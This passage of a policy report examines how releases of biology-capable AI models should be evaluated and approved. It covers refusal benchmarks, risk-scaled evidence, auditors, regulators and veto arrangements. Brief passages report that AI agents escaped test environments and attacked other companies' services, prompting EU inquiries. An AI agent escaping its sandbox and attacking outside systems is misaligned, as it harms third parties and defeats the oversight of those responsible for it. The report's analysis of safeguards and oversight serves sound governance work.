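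GovAI's report acknowledges that current tests mostly cover the model's own safeguards and leave out access controls and monitoring. It outlines questions evaluators could ask about these and suggests combining the answers into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. The proposal is preliminary, and the report does not include results from trying it. A combined level could also hide a weak safeguard behind a strong one, so a developer should publish the separate results as well.

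### From refusal rates to risk

Even comparable refusal rates are not estimates of risk. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks from many fields. They found that 170 test only for known risks with fixed triggers, and two test for unforeseen ones. For 166, the main result is a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and Yu and colleagues found a principled reason for the distinction in 14 of those.

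They make ten recommendations, based on methods that engineers use for dangerous machinery. Benchmark authors should state which risks they leave out, look for new kinds of failure, and combine the likelihood of harm with its severity. One recommendation comes with a formula that takes into account how often people make each kind of request:

Exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

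Yu and colleagues apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. Two of their four results don't follow from the formula, so the table also gives the correct values.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Exposure as published | Exposure by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.007% | 0.007% |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1.15% | 0.15% |
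| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.12% | 0.90% |

The published exposure for violence cannot be right, because it is larger than that category's entire share of requests. After the correction, sexual content has the highest exposure. Yu and colleagues' point still holds, because the refusal rates all lie between 80% and 98% while the exposures differ by a factor of about 800.

Suppose one in every million requests to a product is a dangerous biology request, and the product refuses 95% of these. Out of a billion requests, it would answer about 50 dangerous ones. That number is more useful to a decision maker than "95%", but it doesn't measure risk, because one of the 50 answers could do more harm than the other 49 together. The calculation also assumes that the share of dangerous requests is fixed. Attackers send more of whatever works, so a developer would have to keep estimating the share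 after release.

### What a drug regulator would ask

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed way to connect evidence with a particular use. Drug companies increasingly use AI to produce data for the agency, and its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes seven steps for judging whether to trust the AI. The company defines the question, describes the model's "context of use" (its exact role in answering the question) and assesses the risk. It then plans suitable tests, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

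The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of FDA's examples, a model alone decides which patients in a trial can go home after a dose of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In the other, a model checks whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. A mistake would still be serious, but staff also measure a sample from each batch, which lowers the risk to medium. FDA wants stricter tests and more detail as the risk increases.

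The guidance is a non-binding draft. It was still not final in July 2026, according to Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*. The same month, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior staff had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. In November, FDA (2026) called a regulatory framework for AI a key priority.

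This approach is suited to deciding whether a biology model is reliable enough, since an institute that checks every answer relies on the model less and needs less evidence. But the draft excludes drug discovery, one of the main reasons companies buy life-science models, so they can't simply follow it.

FDA's approach does not work for misuse. It addresses the risk that a wrong output leads to a bad decision, whereas in misuse a correct output does the harm, so a more accurate model is more dangerous. A drug company also chooses the context of use and has good reason to keep to it, while an attacker chooses a context that the developer wanted to exclude. The company can test its model on data that represents its patients, but nobody has a representative sample of future attackers. A developer could still state the intended use first and scale the evidence to the risk, as in FDA's approach,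 but would also need red-teaming, vetting and monitoring to address people who ignore that use.

### Is this too slow and too expensive?

A company could reasonably object that no model would reach the market on time under this standard. The results of the 2025 laboratory trial came out only after newer models were on sale. Delay also harms people if a model would have helped someone develop a drug sooner. And a careful company may lose users to a less careful one, as the platform operator in Anthropic's first case showed.

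Running expensive tests only on models that score high on cheap ones would have worked well a few years ago, but it would save little now. In the invented example at the start of this section, 750 of the 1,000 models score high, so the cheap test eliminates the need for only a quarter of the expensive tests. The leading models now outscore most experts on virology questions, so screening them this way would save almost nothing.

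It is more promising to scale the requirements with access and severity, as FDA and GovAI both suggest. For a model that scores high on dangerous topics, the requirements could look like this:

| Release | Evidence needed first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted institutes | Benchmarks, agent tests, refusal tests and red-teaming on the product, and a test of the vetting | Few users, and the developer can withdraw access |
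| The public, through the developer's own service | All of the above except the vetting test, plus longer red-teaming and an uplift trial with a model of similar ability | Many unknown users, but the developer can still add filters or close accounts |
| Public weights | All the evidence for a public service, plus tests after further training and with every removable safeguard removed | The developer can't take the model back |

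A developer could skip the trial for a model that scores low after strong elicitation, even for a public release. Later releases would also take less work than the first, because the developer can reuse its vetting procedure and monitoring tests and repeat only the tests whose results a new version might have changed. It should repeat the refusal tests for every release, since BioTIER's results shifted within weeks under the same model names.

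Developers also use biological tests for smaller decisions. NTI lists strengthening safeguards, restricting access and increasing monitoring, as well as changing release plans. Evidence too weak to justify selling a model to the public may be enough to justify more monitoring, which a developer can start the same day.

Scaling doesn't fully answer the objection. A company that publishes weights would face the longest wait. Small developers and universities release many of the open design tools but are the least able to pay for trials, so some would need shared tests or outside money. Tools with no plausible route to severe harm should be exempt from most of the list.

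A limited release lets scientists benefit while the slower trials run, and it produces evidence about usefulness that no benchmark can. It produces much less evidence about misuse, because if vetting works, hardly any attackers will be among the 200 institutes. A year without incidents there would therefore not show that the same model is ready for the public.

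## Who should decide

Once a developer has finished a safety case, someone has to review it and approve or reject it. For most releases on record, the same company ran most of the tests, judged the results and made the decision. These are separate tasks, and an organisation that is good at one may be a poor choice for another.

### Three tasks

Producing evidence means running the benchmarks, refusal tests and trials. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on virology, for example, but had no say over the release. Judging evidence means deciding whether it supports the developer's claim. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, it accepted the claim that they sufficiently reduced the risk. An outside reviewer might have asked for measurements of the vetting and monitoring first. The last task is to decide how much risk is acceptable in return for the benefit.

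No test can settle how much risk is acceptable, because people who agree on every fact can still disagree about what to do. Suppose everyone accepts that a release would speed up medical research enough to save 100 lives a year. They also accept that it would add a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills five million people. The release is worthwhile if:

b > w × p × d

Here b is the number of lives saved each year, p is the yearly chance of the epidemic, d is the number of people it would kill, and w is how heavily a death from misuse counts compared with a life saved. The release causes an average of 50 deaths a year (p × d), so someone who sets w at 1 would approve it and someone who sets it above 2 would not. A person might choose 3 because the victims never agreed to the risk, or because a society recovers more easily from many small losses than from one very large one.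 Better tests could improve the estimate of p, which in reality would be very uncertain, but no experiment can measure w.

A benchmark can't show how much harm should count as catastrophic, and companies and legislators have already set different limits. OpenAI's framework covers only harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois sets the limit at 50 people or $1 billion, as California does. If a model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon that killed 200 people, the harm would be catastrophic under both state laws but too small for OpenAI's framework.

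The tasks overlap, since a reviewer can't say whether the evidence is sufficient without knowing how much certainty is required. How much proof to require depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Opus 4 extra protections without waiting for proof of danger. Whoever decides on acceptable risk should therefore set the standard of proof before the reviewers see any results.

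### The case for and against each candidate

Developers know their systems best. They can test a model before anyone else sees it, and if they find a problem after release, they can add a filter or close an account the same day. Google, for example, probably added or changed a filter on Gemini 3.1 Pro after its release. Public bodies rarely move that fast, so developers will make most of the small decisions under any arrangement.

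Developers earn money from a release but bear only part of the harm if it goes wrong, because an epidemic could do far more damage than a company could ever pay for. Developers also write their own thresholds and can reword them, as Anthropic did with CB-2. And they may know less about their systems than outsiders assume. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in November 2026 that AI companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She was talking about agents that had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' services, but her remark weakens the general argument that developers know best.

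Independent evaluators and auditors have less to gain from a release than developers do. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared them to accountants when he spoke in favour of a California bill on AI auditors. Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings, reports that he argued "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". Accountants can check whether a company's accounts are honest without running the company, and an AI auditor could likewise check whether a developer ran the tests it described.

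Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told the same committee that the bill was premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards. She was representing businesses that would face the audits, but her objection has merit for biology. Accountants share detailed rules, while specialists in biological risk could not agree on whether the Virology Capabilities Test was saturated. An auditor can reliably check whether a company followed its own procedure, but will find it much harder to judge whether the procedure was good enough, at least until the field agrees on more.

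Evaluators also depend on developers for access. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 and could not test the filters that customers would face. Payment is another problem, since an evaluator who gives bad news may not get hired again, even if no contract ties the fee to the result. To address this, developers could pay into a common fund and a public agency could choose the evaluator. As Levi and colleagues describe, Illinois already lets an agency charge large developers a share of the cost of running its AI law, though not the cost of the audits.

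Governments have the best claim to decide on acceptable risk, because a release exposes people who never bought the product and voters can remove a government that decides badly. Governments also have secret intelligence about who is trying to build weapons, which no company can see in full. They also control other defences. Steph Guerra, who built up the US government's capacity to test AI models for national security risks, argued in a RAND podcast (2026) that no single protection is bulletproof and several layers have to work together. For example, a model may be safer to release in a country where DNA sellers check every order, which a government can require but a developer can't.

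Britain's experience suggests that, with enough money, governments can avoid being slow and short of experts, which is the usual objection to giving them this role. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (News Times, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute published findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. The article puts the institute's government backing at £360 million, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The findings on Mythos show that a well-funded public body can do some useful testing within days, although Anthropic had withheld that model over cybersecurity, and a biology trial would have taken much longer.

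Governments also have their own interests. They want investment, buy AI products and compete with other countries, so they may be too lenient with companies at home or too strict with foreign ones. A government also has legitimacy only within its own borders, although an epidemic would spread beyond them.

Research institutions and their biosafety committees know the local work. If a laboratory asks OpenAI for help with a virus, the committee can say whether the laboratory studies that virus, who is trained to handle it and whether the project has approval. An AI company would find this hard to check from abroad. In the United States, federal policy also requires institutions to review certain dual-use experiments. A presidential order of May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directed officials to revise or replace the 2024 version. Rules of this kind apply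 to the experiments and do not give anyone the power to stop an AI release.

But the committee sees only its own users. If ten institutes received similar odd requests for access, each committee would see one and might not be concerned, while the developer could see all ten. A committee inside a secret weapons programme would approve the work. So institutions are well placed to vouch for people and projects, but they can't judge whether a product is safe to offer elsewhere.

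Medicines regulators have the most experience of weighing benefits against risks, and they can keep a product off the market. If a biology model helps to design a drug, the drug still has to go through trials before patients can buy it. Trials catch many of the model's mistakes, though sometimes only after the company has worked for years on a bad candidate. The FDA's draft framework for AI doesn't cover drug discovery. Medicines regulators also can't stop someone from using a model to make a biological weapon, because they review products that companies want to sell. A regulator could help to judge whether a model is reliable enough for a particular medical use, but it has no authority over the answers people get from a general chat model.

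### Who holds the power now

Only one of the bodies and laws in this table includes a power to take a model off the market because of its risks.

| Body or measure | Main power or duty | Can it stop or reverse a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demand information, test models, require safeguards, impose fines | Yes, within the European Union |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models that developers share | No |
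| US CAISI | Test models that developers share | No |
| California SB 813 | Set criteria for approved verification organisations by 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Register AI auditors from 2029 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Require an independent audit every year from 2028 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Require published safety plans and incident reports | No |
| White House accord | Promises by six companies | No |

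The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how these powers escalate. The office can first demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can then require the developer to add safeguards or, in the most extreme case, to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

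A developer can release a model without the office's approval, so the office usually has to find a problem and act on it after release. Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* allows the Commission to require extra safeguards where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. For a restriction or recall, the article requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate. A recall could work well for a chat model that runs on the developer's computers, but if the developer had published the weights, downloaded copies would stay in use.

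The European Commission prefers to start with informal technical talks and use its formal powers only if the talks fail. A developer can offer commitments during a dialogue, and Christoph notes that the Commission can make them binding. For a product like GPT-Rosalind, this could turn a voluntary description of the vetting into a legal duty.

The office has used its new powers cautiously so far. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some of the questions were about outside testing and how developers monitor a model after release, the subjects on which OpenAI's June system card gave the least detail, but the answers are not public.

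A Commission spokesman warned on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). ECO reports that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about escaped agents, and that Virkkunen said it had learned of some incidents from the press. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal investigations could begin in December or January. The Commission said it had only requested information. All of this concerns cyberattacks, so nobody yet knows how the office would treat a biology model.

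Staffing may limit what the unit that supervises the riskiest models can do. Christoph calls the unit small and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff by 2030.

Britain and the United States have government bodies that test AI systems but have no veto. The chemical and biological team at the UK's AI Security Institute says it aims to inform decisions by governments and developers. The American body, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards and does not license products. Both can tell a developer about a serious problem they find, but neither can order it to act. A developer that wanted good relations with the government would probably listen anyway.

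### What the American laws require

Illinois has the strictest state law on audits. Under SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act, and the company must publish a redacted version of the report. The law firm Akerman compares the act to securities law because the act does not let Illinois say which models are good or bad. A developer that sets itself lenient rules could follow them and get a clean report. Under the law, auditors help judge the evidence, but the company still decides what risk is acceptable.

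The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Levi and colleagues give a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.006% of that revenue. The European maximum of 3% would be $1.5 billion. Bad publicity from a critical audit might matter more to such a company than the $3 million fine.

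California signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to publish criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The assessed company may pay them at market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result. Under the statute (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), nobody has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit to deploy a model. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a past audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. A developer might therefore want an audit for its own protection.

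AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only those on it may sell audits of the controls that state law requires. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The official summary of the final law mentions only jobs that an auditor seeks or accepts during the audit, along with a general ban on conflicts of interest. An auditor who hopes to work for the company later may still hesitate to write a harsh report.

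New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is much like the Illinois law but doesn't require audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California, New York and Illinois as sharing a core template, which California set earlier with SB 53. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Prompt reports could help officials limit the damage from a bad release, but only after it has happened.

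These laws leave out many models that matter for biology. The Illinois rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Specialised design models take far less computation to train than large chat models, so most of them probably fall below the first limit, even if a rich university or company publishes them. The European powers over general-purpose models probably don't cover a model that handles only DNA.

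The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Ignoring the accord would embarrass a signatory but would not break any law. A binding federal standard could still take over some of the states' work. Illinois would let developers rely on one if it also matched the state's requirements for risk assessments and audits, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm.

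### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI against disease. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the government's announcement, which appears in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. It will also work with Britain's medicines regulator to prepare for health emergencies and inform the regulation of AI-designed drugs. Its stated mission gives it no role in approving model releases. The AI Security Institute remains responsible for testing new models and received another £120 million in the same package, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

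The lab would be a doubtful choice to decide whether models should be released anyway. The government is contributing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million, mostly in credits for using their models. OpenAI's share includes trusted access through its Rosalind Biodefense programme, so the lab will be a customer for the kind of product it would have to judge. It could still produce useful evidence, because a public laboratory using vetted models every day should learn how often they help and how often they refuse legitimate work.

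### Ways to divide the authority

The three tasks can go to different organisations. The main options differ in who judges the evidence and who accepts the risk.

| Arrangement | Who judges the evidence | Who accepts the risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer decides and publishes its reasons | Developer | Developer | The developer bears only part of the harm |
| The developer decides and hires an outside auditor | Auditor, against the developer's own rules | Developer | A company with lenient rules can pass |
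| The developer proposes, independent reviewers report, and a public body can veto releases above a threshold | Reviewers | Public body above the threshold, developer below it | The public body needs expert staff and a good threshold |
| The government licenses every release | Government | Government | Harmless tools wait in the same queue as dangerous ones |

Giving a public body a veto over products above a risk threshold fits the tasks best. Developers would still produce much of the evidence and could release most products without approval. The public body would write the threshold, because deciding what counts as too dangerous is a value judgement that a company should not make alone. A company would also find it harder to reword a threshold that it did not write.

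Requiring both the developer and the public body to approve a release makes wrongful approvals less common but wrongful rejections more common. Suppose each would wrongly approve 30% of unacceptable releases and wrongly reject 10% of acceptable ones. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve only 9% of the unacceptable releases (0.3 × 0.3), but at least one would reject 19% of the acceptable ones (1 − 0.9²). In practice their mistakes would not be independent, especially if the public body saw only the developer's tests. The independent reviewers are there partly to prevent this, so they need their own access to the model.

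The workload looks manageable. OpenAI and Anthropic together released at least a dozen models or products relevant to biology in 2026. If each review took ten people six weeks, twelve reviews would take 720 weeks of work, or about 16 full-time staff. Including other companies might triple that to about 48, still well below the 160 people that Pour Demain wants for the AI Office's wider duties. Recruiting staff may be harder than paying them, because few people know both virology and AI testing, and companies compete for those who do.

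If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed public body will let everything through, but if it counts as refusal, the body will block useful products for no reason. A sensible compromise is to treat a missed deadline as approval when the developer can reverse the release, and to require explicit approval when it can't.

A government could use a veto to punish a company it dislikes or protect one it favours. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would limit this, as would restricting the veto to severe harm. The government also couldn't force a release, because the developer would have to propose it first.

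### A vetted release

If a developer wants to offer 200 research institutes a version of its model that refuses fewer requests, it writes the safety case and proposes the release. The institutes' biosafety committees confirm who will use the model and for which projects. Independent reviewers then test the vetting by having impostors apply for access, and test the monitoring by planting conversations it should flag.

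In the earlier estimate, ten people a year with harmful aims tried to get access. About 0.2 a year would succeed if all ten were outsiders, and about 0.8 if one was a real scientist at an approved institute. Suppose the public body has set a limit of 0.5 successes a year for a model of this ability. The reviewers' job is to say which estimate the evidence supports, not to decide what the limit should be.

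If they think an insider is likely, the developer has to improve its monitoring before release. The nine outsiders account for 0.18 a year (9 × 0.1 × 0.2), which leaves 0.32 for the insider. Monitoring would therefore have to stop such a person 68% of the time, up from the 40% in the earlier estimate. The developer could instead propose a different fix, such as withholding the riskiest answers, and ask the reviewers to test that.

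The public body then has, say, 30 days to object. If it doesn't, the release goes ahead, since the developer can still close accounts or withdraw the model. In return, the developer reports every few months how many applicants it rejected, how many users it suspended and how many legitimate requests the model refused. If the developer later wants to add university groups, it proposes that as a new release, and the reviewers repeat only the tests that the change affects.

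### A release of public weights

Suppose a university wants to publish the weights of a biological design model. If the model could not plausibly lead to severe harm, it falls below the threshold and the university can publish it at once. Most scientific tools should be published this way, because open models let other researchers check results and let poorer laboratories work without paying a company.

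If the model may be above the threshold, a public institute, such as Britain's, could run the tests or pay for them when the research group that built the model lacks the money. Independent reviewers would train copies of the model further, including on the kinds of data the group left out, and report how much its dangerous abilities grew. They would also have to judge how much a team with more money or time could increase those abilities, and they should state in their report how unsure they are.

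The public body would have to approve this release explicitly, and it should accept a lower yearly risk than for the vetted product. Suppose each release adds a 0.1% chance of severe harm a year. If the vetted developer notices the danger and withdraws its model after a year, the total risk is 0.1%. People could keep using public weights for 20 years, which would bring the total to about 2% (1 − 0.999²⁰), even if better tools never made the model more dangerous. If the body is unsure, it could let the university share the weights with a few secure laboratories first. Anyone there could leak them, but some scientists could benefit while the tests continued.

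One government's veto can't stop a developer in another country from publishing a similar model, but governments could at least share evidence. Christoph describes an international network that is developing common approaches to evaluation, with members including the European Union, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Common approaches could let a reviewer in Tokyo use results from London, although the Japanese government would still have to decide how much risk to accept.
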